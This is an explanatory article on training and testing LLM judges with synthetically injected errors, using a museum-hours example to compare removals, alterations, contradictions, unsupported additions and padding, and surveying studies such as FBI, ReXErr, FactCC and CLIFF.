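# Synthetic error injection for training LLM judges: removing, altering, contradicting and padding answers to create labelled negatives

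## LLM judges and the shortage of labelled wrong answers

An LLM judge, also called an evaluator, is a large language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because plain string matching rejects right answers that use unexpected wording. They use the verdicts in benchmark scores and release decisions, and sometimes as the reward signal when training a model.

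Synthetic error injection creates training data for these judges. A developer takes an answer that agrees with a trusted one, deliberately introduces an error, and labels the result "incorrect". Developers do this because judges miss a lot of errors and real wrong answers with trustworthy labels are hard to collect.

### What a judge receives and returns

Suppose someone asks when a museum is open and what it costs. The trusted answer, called the reference answer, has four facts: the museum opens at 10:00, closes at 18:00, is shut on Mondays and charges 12 euros. A model generates the answer "Visitors can come from ten to six on any day except Monday, and a ticket is €12." This answer is consistent because it agrees with the reference on all four facts, although the wording differs.

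A judge that grades against a reference answer receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had their judges reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Other set-ups ask for a score, often with an explanation. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. For example, a judge whose training data contained an old ticket price of 10 euros might mark that price correct even though the reference gives 12.

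Often there is no short reference, only a longer document that contains the facts. The judge would then receive the museum's whole visitor page and have to find the four facts itself. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a medical version, in which the judge checks a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation it was written from. A judge can also work with neither a reference nor a source. It then has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training, which may be enough to check a sum but is of little use for checking a particular museum's closing time.

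All of these are compatible with pointwise judging, where the judge grades one answer alone. In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two answers to the same question. Pairwise judging is easier to score, but it doesn't show whether the winner is right, since both answers could be wrong. It also needs a second answer, and a deployed judge that has to accept or reject one reply usually has nothing to compare it with.

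### Counting a judge's mistakes

To test a judge, a developer needs answers whose true labels are already known. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from an example in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), in which a judge screened 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Here, a violation counts as a wrong answer.

| | Judge flags it as wrong | Judge accepts it |
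| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is wrong | Caught error (true positive): 63 | Missed error (false negative): 20 |
| Answer is correct | False alarm (false positive): 133 | Correct acceptance (true negative): 784 |

Five measures follow from these cells:

- Error recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags: 63 / 83, or 76%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the judge flags: 133 / 917, or 14.5%.
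- The precision of flags is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong: 63 / 196, or 32%.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that the judge labels correctly: (63 + 784) / 1,000, or 85%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of error recall and the share of correct answers accepted: (76% + 85.5%) / 2, or 81%.

Error recall means little without the false-alarm rate beside it, because a judge that flags everything has an error recall of 100%. Accuracy and precision also shift with the proportion of wrong answers in the test set, while balanced accuracy does not. (A second judge in the same example caught only 47 of the 83 violations and still had the higher accuracy.)

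The meaning of recall and precision depends on which class a paper counts as positive, so readers need to check. The table above treats the error as positive, but many papers treat "correct" as positive. Their recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which can be high even if the judge catches almost no errors. Their precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention. Thakur and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their general analysis of precision and recall counts "correct" as positive, but the recall in their breakdown of error types is error recall. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a test of judges on document-based answers, treats the error as positive, so its recall of 84.6% on answers that followed a planted false claim is also error recall.

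### Why labelled errors are scarce

A good system gets most things right, so a random sample of its answers contains few errors. In SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, 89% of the majority ratings for consistency are the top mark, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). A developer cannot pick out a balanced set in advance, because nobody knows which answers are wrong until someone has checked them. At an error rate of 5%, finding 1,000 wrong answers means checking about 20,000.

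That checking can be slow. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors reviewing model-written code for OpenAI took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They had a median of five years' experience with Python. At that pace, 20,000 answers would take more than 16,000 hours. Short factual answers are faster to check, but an answer about medicine or law still needs someone who knows the field.

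Even then, people miss errors. McAleese and colleagues ran a model trained to write criticisms of answers over ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When this critic flagged a problem, human reviewers checked the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without help, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the gap between the figures overstates how much the criticism helped reviewers. Still, the first annotators had clearly rated a fair number of bad answers as flawless.

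Doctors often miss errors in plausible medical text. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the erroneous drafts, and the medical reference service Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of them were sent unedited. The study was small, but the miss rate is too high for sample size to explain.

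Trusted answers also have flaws. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections of notes averaged about 11 and 7 per note. This is a strict count, since a concise note can legitimately leave things out. All these oversights bias a judge towards accepting errors, because an error that the annotator misses is labelled "correct" in the training data.

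Error injection turns consistent answers into wrong ones. A developer might move the museum's closing time to 19:00 or leave out the Monday closure. The error's type and place are known from the start, and the original answer supplies a matching example with the opposite label. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, partly so that raters could check criticisms against a known bug. More recent versions use models to insert the errors. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), one model rewrites an answer so that its label should flip, and a second model compares the two versions in both orders. The pair goes into the training data of a small pointwise judge only if both comparisons fit the original label. Error injection depends on the edit really making the answer wrong, and on injected errors being similar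 enough to natural errors, the ones that models make without being asked to.

### What judges miss without such training

Damaging good answers can also be used to test LLM judges. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) introduces FBI, a benchmark built from 500 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo answered each prompt and then damaged the answers, following instructions for 22 categories of error, including misspellings, wrong units, swapped names and removed facts. Students with a background in the field vetted the damaged versions. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 contain an error that should lower the score, and 516 have only harmless changes, such as a paraphrase.

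What counts as a miss depends on the kind of judging. For pointwise judging without a reference, it is a score that stays the same after the damage. For pairwise judging, it is a failure to prefer the original, and for judging against a reference, a perfect score for the damaged answer. Across the models and strategies, the judges missed more than half of the errors on average. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge without a reference, had these results:

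| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Long-form writing errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless edits treated correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise, no reference | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Pairwise, with detailed rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Pointwise, with reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The reference seems to help a lot, but part of the improvement may come from the scoring. In the bottom row, any deduction counts as catching the error, so a judge that never gives full marks would look perfect. Llama-3-70B came close to this with a reference, missing only 1% of factual errors but giving full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits. More elaborate instructions did not help pointwise judging without a reference. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a grading rubric, the share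 of factual errors it missed rose to 73%.

These models and their percentages are long out of date, but the tendency to err towards accepting answers has lasted longer. Thakur and colleagues estimated how often a judge says "correct" when it does not reliably reach the right verdict, and got 69% for GPT-4 and 90% for Llama-3-70B, though one small judge, JudgeLM-7B, leaned the other way. A year later, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) still described judges as biased towards confirming answers and better at recognising right answers than wrong ones.

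LLM judges are particularly weak at detecting missing content. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4, given the reference answer, flagged 98.3% of answers that named a wrong entity but only 33.9% of answers that gave too little detail. Fox and colleagues found a similar split in August 2026 with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each pair differing by a single error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one, where 0.5 is chance. Their eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. All eight used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered the scores somewhat, but the split also appeared with a Gemini-family judge. They attribute it to the fact that an omission leaves no text to point at. For example, an answer about a museum can leave out the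 Monday closure and still read well.

The amount of evidence a judge is given matters at least as much as the type of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) tested this on AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. The judges graded records of these actions rather than checking answers against a reference, but the design is unusually clean. Ghafouri began with 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and made 416 copies with exactly one fault each. There were eight types of fault, including a wrong patient, a tenfold dose error, a skipped laboratory check and a misreported value. Another 60 copies had harmless edits. Six open-weight models judged every record separately, under several instructions and with varying amounts of evidence.

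Her main measure is the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged. In other words, it is error recall minus the false-alarm rate over matched pairs, so a judge that flags everything gets zero. With the instruction to check each step, the averages over the six judges were:

| What the judge sees | Difference, faults that leave the final answer unchanged | Difference, faults that change the final answer | Correct records flagged |
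| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first zero is unavoidable, because a judge that sees only the final answer receives the same input twice if a fault leaves that answer unchanged. The zero beside it is more informative. There the answer did change, but the judges still could not tell the versions apart because they had nothing to check it against. A judge without a reference has the same problem with the museum's closing time, since nothing about "19:00" looks wrong. The judges also flagged more than half of the correct records, so the lack of evidence did not make them cautious.

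The judges did well when they could see the system's responses, but not well enough to run unsupervised. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, and if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. The judges were open-weight models with at most 120 billion parameters, and stronger ones exist, so the exact figures will not apply to every system.

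Misreported values remained the hardest fault to detect. Even with all the evidence, a majority of the judges flagged only 35% of them, against 100% of the wrong-patient and wrong-unit faults. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that came with a "safe" verdict, and nine of them stated that the reported value contradicted the record. More evidence would not fix those nine verdicts, but training on labelled examples of the same mistake might.

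## The four edits and the label each one deserves

Before injecting an error, a developer has to define it precisely enough to know what label the edited answer should get. The usual way is to split the answer and the reference into separate facts and compare them. Most injected errors are one of four edits: removing a fact, altering a fact, adding a statement that contradicts the reference, or adding a claim the reference doesn't support. Whether the edited answer counts as wrong also depends on the judge's grading rule.

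### Answers as sets of facts

An atomic fact is a statement that contains a single piece of information. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long machine-written texts, checks atomic facts instead of sentences because one sentence can mix true and false information.

Let A be the set of atomic facts in the answer and R the set in the reference. Their overlap, A ∩ R, contains the facts that appear in both, whatever the wording. Two measures follow:

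- Precision is |A ∩ R| / |A|, the share of the answer's facts that the reference supports.
- Completeness is |A ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference's facts that the answer contains.

Precision here is calculated for a single answer, not across many verdicts as it is for a judge's flags. Many papers call completeness "recall". *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas to grade lists that AI agents compile from the web.

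The consistent museum answer ("Visitors can come from ten to six on any day except Monday, and a ticket is €12") has the same four facts as its reference, so both measures are 4/4.

Neither precision nor completeness is enough alone. An answer that gives only the price has precision of 1/1 and completeness of 1/4. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which grades explanations of motor-racing strategy, points out that a model can get perfect precision by stating one safe fact. *FActScore* measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

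The counts depend on how finely someone splits the text. If the opening and closing times count as one fact, R has three facts instead of four and the fractions below change, but the labels stay the same. Every fact also has the same weight, so leaving out the price counts against an answer as much as leaving out the Monday closure.

A more serious problem is that the formulas assume only one right answer. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, give the example of a question asking for three European cities. If the reference answer is "Madrid, Oslo and Prague", then "Paris, Rome and Vienna" is correct but has no overlap with it. Injected errors are easiest to label when the question has a single set of correct facts, as the museum question does.

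### Removing a fact

For a removal, the developer picks a fact that the question asks for, deletes every phrase that expresses it and repairs the grammar, leaving the other facts unchanged. The museum answer becomes "Visitors can come from ten to six, and a ticket is €12." The three remaining facts are correct, so precision is 3/3, but completeness falls to 3/4. Under any rule that requires a full answer, this version is incorrect because it omits the Monday closure, and someone relying on it could turn up on a Monday.

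A careless deletion can make a claim false instead of removing it. Cutting only "except Monday" leaves "on any day", which is false for Mondays. The answer still makes four claims, but one is now wrong, so this is an alteration even though the editor only deleted text.

The omission edit in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has this ambiguity. The paper builds a benchmark for pairwise judges by planting errors in correct answers, and the omission edit deletes one essential limiting condition, such as a contraindication or a legal exception. Deleting "unless the patient is pregnant" from a dosing recommendation removes a fact and also makes the recommendation too broad. A separate edit for overclaims removes hedges so that a qualified statement becomes absolute.

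Skill at detecting one type of error does not seem to carry over to another. Across the seven judges tested, the ranking on omissions correlated at −0.32 with the ranking on overclaims and −0.86 with the ranking on fabricated facts. Seven judges are too few to establish much, but this is a reason not to assume that training on one edit will help with the others. On a harder set of 139 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (76%) but chose the better answer in only 37% of the omission pairs, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in 57%, though there were only 30 such pairs. The wrong answers also contained one or two extra true statements, so some judges may have given more weight to the extra detail than to the omission.

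A deletion does not always remove the fact. If another sentence of the answer says the museum is open Tuesday to Sunday, the answer still implies that it is closed on Monday. And if the reference contains a detail nobody asked for, such as the year the museum was founded, an answer without it is still correct. Replacing the closing time with "early evening" is harder to classify, because the answer no longer gives the exact time but still tells the reader roughly when the museum closes. A developer who makes edits like this needs to decide how exact an answer has to be.

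### Altering a fact

An alteration changes one claim and keeps the number of claims the same. The developer picks a claim with a definite value, such as a time, price, name or place, and swaps in another value of the same type. In the museum answer, "from ten to six" becomes "from ten to seven". Three of the answer's four claims now match the reference, so precision and completeness are both 3/4. Both measures fall because the answer has gained a false claim and lost a true one.

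The new value has to be plausible, or the judge could reject it without looking at the reference. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) damages reference answers to test evaluation metrics. One of its edits swaps a name, date or location for a plausible but wrong one, and the result must still attempt to answer the question. An alteration can also change a relationship instead of a value. One edit from Li and colleagues reverses a single logical relationship, such as the direction of cause and effect, and leaves the wording almost the same.

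Some changes to a value leave the answer acceptable. "18:00" and "6 pm" mean the same time, and "about €12" would satisfy most people who ask what a ticket costs. The change should be clearly larger than the tolerance the grading rule allows.

Altering one fact can also make the answer contradict itself if another fact depends on it. Suppose the answer also mentions that the museum is open for eight hours a day. If the developer changes the closing time but leaves the eight hours alone, the judge can find the error by arithmetic, without checking the reference. To train the judge to compare answers with the reference, the developer has to change both figures so that they still agree.

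### Contradictions and unsupported additions

To add a contradiction, the developer keeps the whole answer and appends a statement incompatible with a fact in the reference, such as "The museum closes at 19:00." The answer now makes five claims, four of which match the reference. Precision is 4/5 and completeness is 4/4.

An unsupported addition also keeps the whole answer, but the new claim is about something the reference doesn't cover, such as "Parking is free." The answer again makes five claims, four of which match the reference, so precision is 4/5 and completeness is 4/4.

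So the two counts cannot distinguish these edits, even though the errors are different. If the reference is right, the claim about the closing time must be false, but the claim about parking could be true. Distinguishing them requires a third test that checks whether any claim in the answer conflicts with the reference. This matches the three labels of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* makes the same distinction, labelling a claim "contradicted" if the source data contain the relevant fact and the claim differs from it, and "unverifiable" if the data lack the fact.

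| Museum answer | Precision | Completeness | Claims in conflict with the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent answer | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 |
| Monday closure removed | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Closing time altered to 19:00 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| "The museum closes at 19:00" added | 4/5 | 4/4 | 1 |
| "Parking is free" added | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0 |

Some published schemes omit the third test. Gupta and colleagues use the category "correct with extraneous answers" for a response that contains every right item and at least one wrong one, and both of the additions above would fall into it. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* defines its most severe level of damage as an answer that is either completely unsupported by the source passage or explicitly contradicts it. Grouping errors this way is fine for ranking answers by quality, but it doesn't record which error the judge should have found.

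An edit can contradict the reference, another sentence of the same answer, or both. The appended closing time contradicts both, because the answer still gives 18:00, while the altered closing time contradicts only the reference. A judge can detect the conflict between 18:00 and 19:00 without reading the reference, so a training set in which every contradiction is appended could teach it to look for inconsistency and ignore the reference. Alterations avoid this problem if the developer changes every mention of the value.

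An answer can also contradict itself without contradicting the reference, as in "Parking is free. Parking costs €5." At least one of these claims is false, but the reference doesn't show which. Both count as unsupported additions, so the answer has a precision of 4/6, a completeness of 4/4 and no conflicts. A developer who wants the judge to catch such errors needs a separate check for them.

### The two meanings of padding

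"Padding" can mean adding claims that the reference does not support, like the one about parking, or making the answer longer without adding any claim. A wordy version of the museum answer might be: "As for when you can visit, the museum is open from ten to six. This applies on any day except Monday, so Monday is the one day to avoid. As for the price, a ticket is €12." This has the same four facts as the original, so it also gets 4/4, 4/4 and no conflicts.

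Padding meant only to repeat an answer can easily add new claims. Li and colleagues lengthened answers with a prompt that allows redundant phrasing and elaboration of existing claims but forbids new facts, arguments or conclusions. But their description of the same step mentions "irrelevant but non-contradictory content", which would allow new claims. Elaborating on existing claims can also introduce new ones. For example, "The museum stays open until six so that people can visit after work" gives a reason that is not in the reference.

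Padding an answer should normally leave its label at "correct", because the reader still gets every fact and nothing false. If a developer labels padded answers "incorrect", length predicts the label, and the judge can do well in training by flagging long answers without checking any facts. In use, it would reject detailed correct answers, and it might accept a short answer with the wrong closing time.

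Some judges favour longer answers. Li and colleagues padded only the wrong answer in each pair and counted how often a judge chose the right one both with and without the padding. On 245 difficult pairs, Llama-3.3-70B managed this 32% of the time. When they polished the style of both answers instead, it chose correctly both before and after the change 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% on both tests, so not every judge has this weakness. Labelling wordy correct answers "incorrect" to counter the bias towards length would teach judges to penalise length instead. Padding right and wrong answers alike, and leaving their labels unchanged, avoids both problems.

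The exception is a task that asks for brevity. One question in the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues asks for a comma-separated list of countries with no additional text. A wordy reply breaks that instruction even if every country is right. It makes sense to record this separately from factual errors, because otherwise the judge gets the same label for two unrelated problems.

### How the grading rule decides the label

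Published grading prompts mostly agree that a missing, altered or contradicted fact makes an answer incorrect. They disagree about additions.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a prompt that classes incomplete and contradictory answers as incorrect and paraphrases as correct. The prompt has no instruction about extra detail, so a judge would probably accept the sentence about parking.

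*Cortex* (Zhang, He et al., 2026), a study of storing new information in a model's weights, uses a more explicit rule to grade factual questions. A correct answer contains all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it, which seems to allow extra detail. But one example in the prompt, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, is puzzling. The reference lists Malia and Sasha, and the prompt marks "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" incorrect on the grounds that it contradicts the reference, although the reference doesn't mention a Susan.

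This makes sense if the question asks for a complete list, because any extra name conflicts with that list. By the same reasoning, "closed on Mondays and Tuesdays" conflicts with a museum reference that lists only Monday. But "Parking is free" does not conflict with the reference, because the question did not ask for a list of the museum's services. So whether an addition is a contradiction can depend on the question as well as the reference.

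The same prompt also counts an answer as incorrect if it repeats itself several times, which is an exception to treating wordiness as harmless. Zhang and colleagues probably included it to catch the repetition that changing a model's weights can cause.

For another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues use a prompt that rejects an answer if it "adds a false claim". This rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the judge has to know whether an added detail, such as free parking, is true even though it isn't in the reference.

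*InfoMem* (Han, Li et al., 2026) takes the strict approach. Its judge accepts an answer only if "nothing meaningful is missing and nothing meaningful is added", and must reject any answer it is unsure about. The sentence about parking fails under this rule even if it is true. A human annotator who applied the same rule agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the answers checked from one benchmark and 96.8% from another. The rule is evidently clear enough to apply consistently, though it rejects true additions that some readers might find useful.

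*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) goes further and rejects any response that is vague, unverifiable or missing critical facts. The judge's prompt contains the question and the response but no reference, so the judge has to use its own knowledge to identify what is missing.

The museum answer with free parking is therefore correct under one rule, incorrect under another, and correct under a third only if parking is free. A judge trained on additions labelled "incorrect" will tend to mark acceptable answers as incorrect when it is used where extra detail is welcome, so the developer has to choose the rule before making the edits.

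One way to postpone the decision is to count claims instead of giving a verdict. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, have a judge sort claims into correct, incorrect, missing and extra. An extra claim is one that appears in the answer but not in the reference. With C, I, M and E for the four counts, their measures are:

- accuracy = C / (C + I + E)
- completeness = C / (C + I + M)
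- error rate = I / (C + I + E)

Applied to the museum answer, they give:

| Edit | C, I, M, E | Accuracy | Completeness | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0/3 |
| Alteration | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Added contradiction | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Unsupported addition | 4, 0, 0, 1 | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0/5 |

Accuracy here is the same as precision, and the error rate serves the same purpose as the conflict test. Completeness is slightly off because the formula assumes that each incorrect claim replaces a correct one. This is true of an alteration but not of an appended sentence, so the answer with the added contradiction scores 4/5 even though it contains every fact in the reference.

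A developer can use these counts to reject any answer with an incorrect or missing claim and tolerate extra ones. But the counts depend on a good reference. When Caillaut and colleagues had an LLM judge compare answers with the source documents, the reference answers contained more unsupported claims than the models' answers did, though they found that the judge sometimes marked down very short answers unfairly. With references like these, an "extra" claim may be a correct fact that the reference should have included.

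Combining precision and completeness into one score brings back the confusion. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark for answers based on documents and images, reports F1, which is 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness). The removal gets 0.86, the alteration 0.75, and both kinds of addition 0.89. An answer with two different closing times therefore beats one that merely leaves out the Monday closure. (*CrossModalQA* also reports exact match, which requires that nothing is missing or unsupported. All four edits fail it.)

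Yotkova and colleagues would put these answers in a different order. They sort answers into eight classes, from best to worst:

1. Exact, equivalent and alternative correct answers, which rank about equally
2. Correct answers with valid extra detail
3. Partial answers
4. Correct answers with false or unsupported extras
5. Other wrong answers
6. Answers that contradict the reference or the premise of the question

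A removal belongs in the third group and an unsupported addition in the fourth, which ranks lower. People and a language model assigned 1,638 examples to these groups fairly consistently, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Valid and invalid extras are still hard to separate automatically. The metric that Yotkova and colleagues propose runs an inference model in both directions, from reference to answer and from answer to reference. Each direction scores the probability of entailment plus 0.30 times the probability of "neutral". The reference-to-answer direction has a weight of 0.85 and the other a weight of 0.15. If the inference model were perfect, the museum edits would score as follows:

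- Removal: 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895, because the reference entails the shorter answer but not the other way round.
- Unsupported addition: 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405, because the answer entails the reference but not the other way round.
- Alteration: 0, because the two contradict each other in both directions.

A true statement about parking would also get 0.405, since the reference supports it no more than a false one. This probably explains much of why the metric ranked valid extras above invalid ones in only 69% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. It ranked exact answers above plainly wrong ones in 98%.

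### An error list for radiology reports

Error lists from particular fields don't map neatly onto the four edits. Rao, Zhang and colleagues, in *ReXErr*, consulted three radiologists to draw up 12 categories of error for chest X-ray reports, and then had GPT-4o insert the errors into real reports. Sorted by what each instruction does to the facts, the categories are:

| Edit | Categories for X-ray reports |
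| --- | --- |
| Removal | None |
| Alteration | Change name of device, change position of device, change severity, change location, change measurement, false negation |
| Contradiction | Add opposite sentence |
| Unsupported addition | Add medical device, false prediction |
| Wordiness | Add repetitions |
| Spelling | Change to homophone, add typo |

The most obvious gap is removal. False negation comes closest, but it changes a finding from present to absent, as when "severe acute pulmonary edema" becomes "no pulmonary edema". This gives a judge a false statement to check, whereas a real omission would leave the edema out. Rao and colleagues built on an earlier list that has a separate category for omitted findings, and they report covering all of that list, so they presumably count false negation as an omission. That choice is unfortunate for training judges, which have particular trouble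 with missing content.

False prediction adds a finding missing from the original report. In the museum example, such an addition could easily be true, but a radiology report is supposed to mention anything important in the image, so an unmentioned fracture is probably absent. The instruction also allows the model to rewrite an existing sentence. In one example, the model replaces the statement that there are no acute bone abnormalities with a suspected broken collarbone, which makes the edit an alteration.

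The "add opposite sentence" instruction is to add a sentence that contradicts an earlier statement in the same report. One edited report states that there is no fluid around the lungs, then concludes that there is a moderate amount on the left. This category requires the whole report. When Rao and colleagues split the reports into single sentences, they relabelled these errors as false predictions and dropped the repetitions category.

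Some conflicts were accidental. In another report, the edit changed the position of a breathing tube from 4.3 cm to 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides but left 4.3 cm in the conclusion, so a judge could catch the alteration by comparing the two sections. Other alterations were implausible, such as replacing "pacemaker" with "breathing tube" in a sentence about leads in the heart.

The spelling and repetition categories matter most for anyone who reuses the data. Each edited report has three errors, and the published frequencies imply one from each of three groups: changes to existing details, added or negated findings, and language errors. The language errors are split equally among opposite sentences, repetitions, homophones and typos, so about three quarters of the edited reports contain a repetition or a spelling error. The label on the whole report is still correct, because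 every edited report also has an added or negated finding.

In the labels for single sentences, "This has been seen on muitiple images" counts as an error, although its only fault is the spelling. That label is useful for a proofreading tool, but it would teach a judge of factual correctness to flag typos. A developer training such a judge should relabel these sentences as correct or leave them out.

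## Writing the edits with rules, language models and people

Developers often need tens of thousands of edits. The oldest method uses a program that swaps words according to fixed rules. Most recent projects prompt a language model instead, and a few pay people to edit answers by hand.

### Rules that swap words

FactCC, an early example of training on rule-written errors, is a classifier that checks sentences from machine-written summaries against the news article they summarise. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained it entirely on errors written by a program. They had tried to collect more labels from crowd workers, but the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be reliable.

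The program needs only a collection of unlabelled articles. It picks a random sentence from an article and treats it as a claim. The claim is correct because the article contains it word for word. The program then makes new versions of it:

- Back-translation produces more correct claims. A translation service turns the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English, which changes some of the wording but should keep the meaning.
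- An entity swap replaces the name of a person, place or institution with another name from the same article.
- A number swap does the same with dates and other figures.
- A pronoun swap changes, for example, "his estranged wife" to "your estranged wife".
- Negation adds "not" after an auxiliary verb or removes it, so "snow was predicted" becomes "snow wasn't predicted".

The last four edits produce incorrect claims. The program applies them to back-translated sentences as well as copied ones, so the classifier can't treat reworded text as a sign of either label. It also duplicates or deletes random words in claims of both classes, to imitate the clumsy output of summarisation models at the time. This step could make a few labels wrong. For example, if the program deletes "not" from a correct claim, the claim becomes false but keeps the label "correct".

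Kryściński and colleagues produced 1,003,355 training examples, 50.2% of them incorrect, and used them to fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018. The model read the whole article and one claim, then classified the claim as consistent or inconsistent with the article. They used 931 hand-labelled sentences to choose the best version of the classifier and another 503 to test it. Both sets came from summaries written by real systems, so the test measured how well the classifier handled natural errors.

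FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, where guessing would get 50%. The same BERT model got 51.5% after training on MNLI, a standard collection of entailment examples, and 52% after training on FEVER, a fact-checking collection. Some of this gap probably comes from the type of text used in training rather than the injected errors, since FactCC had trained on the same kind of news articles as the test and the other two classifiers had not. FactCC's advantage was much smaller in a second test, in which models had to rank a correct claim above an incorrect one. It got 30% of the pairs wrong, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier entailment model.

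Because the location of each edit is known, the edited examples can also be used to train a classifier to locate the error. A version of FactCC that highlights the suspect words had a balanced accuracy of 73%, almost the same as the original's. When crowd workers saw its highlights, their average time per claim fell from 225 to 178 seconds, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

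Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules after studying the mistakes of summarisation models, which mostly involved wrong names, numbers and pronouns. Most of the errors that FactCC misclassified were violations of common sense. People spot these easily, but it is hard to write a rule that produces them. FactCC also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between two of them.

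FactCC is also likely to be weak on heavily reworded text. The method assumes that summaries mostly paraphrase single sentences or short passages, as those from 2019 models did, so every training claim stays close to one sentence of the article. A current model's answer may combine facts from five paragraphs in entirely new wording, and FactCC's training data contains no examples of this.

Rule-based edits are also made without regard to meaning. One of FactCC's swaps turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because the program keeps people and places in the same group. A judge could reject that phrase without reading the article. A swap can also leave a claim true but labelled "incorrect", for example if a program replaces "six" with "18:00" from elsewhere in the source.

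### Hiding a phrase and writing a new one

A swap can only add names that the source already contains, but models often invent new ones. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) had two annotators mark errors in 600 summaries by two models. On XSum, a collection of very short news summaries, 59% of one model's summaries and 44% of the other's contained something that neither the article nor Wikipedia supported.

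Cao and Wang imitated these errors by hiding part of a trusted summary and having a language model replace it. Their example is a summary about an owl that was found emaciated in Flintshire and is now "recuperating well".

| Method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap within a type | Replaces a name with another of the same type from the article | The owl was found in Bettisfield |
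| Mask and fill, one name | Hides a name and has a model fill the gap without seeing the article | The owl was found in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Mask and fill, two phrases | Hides two related phrases and fills both gaps | The owl was found dead in London and is recuperating well |
| Regeneration | Cuts the summary off before a name and has a model that has read the article write the rest | The owl was found in Nottinghamshire and is at a wildlife centre |

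Swapping within a type fixes the "coach Bordeaux" problem, since a place can only replace a place. Mask and fill produces names from outside the article, but the model writes without the article as input, so the new text can be off topic or make no sense, as with the recuperating dead owl. Regeneration stays closer to the article, but it can change everything after the cut, so the edited summary may contain several errors and the developer no longer knows exactly where they are.

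The labels can also be wrong. Cao and Wang kept a generated summary as a negative if it contained a name or a relation between words that was missing from both the article and the original summary. This test detects new text, which can still be true. For example, a summary that replaced "Flintshire" with "North Wales" would pass the test, although Flintshire is in north Wales.

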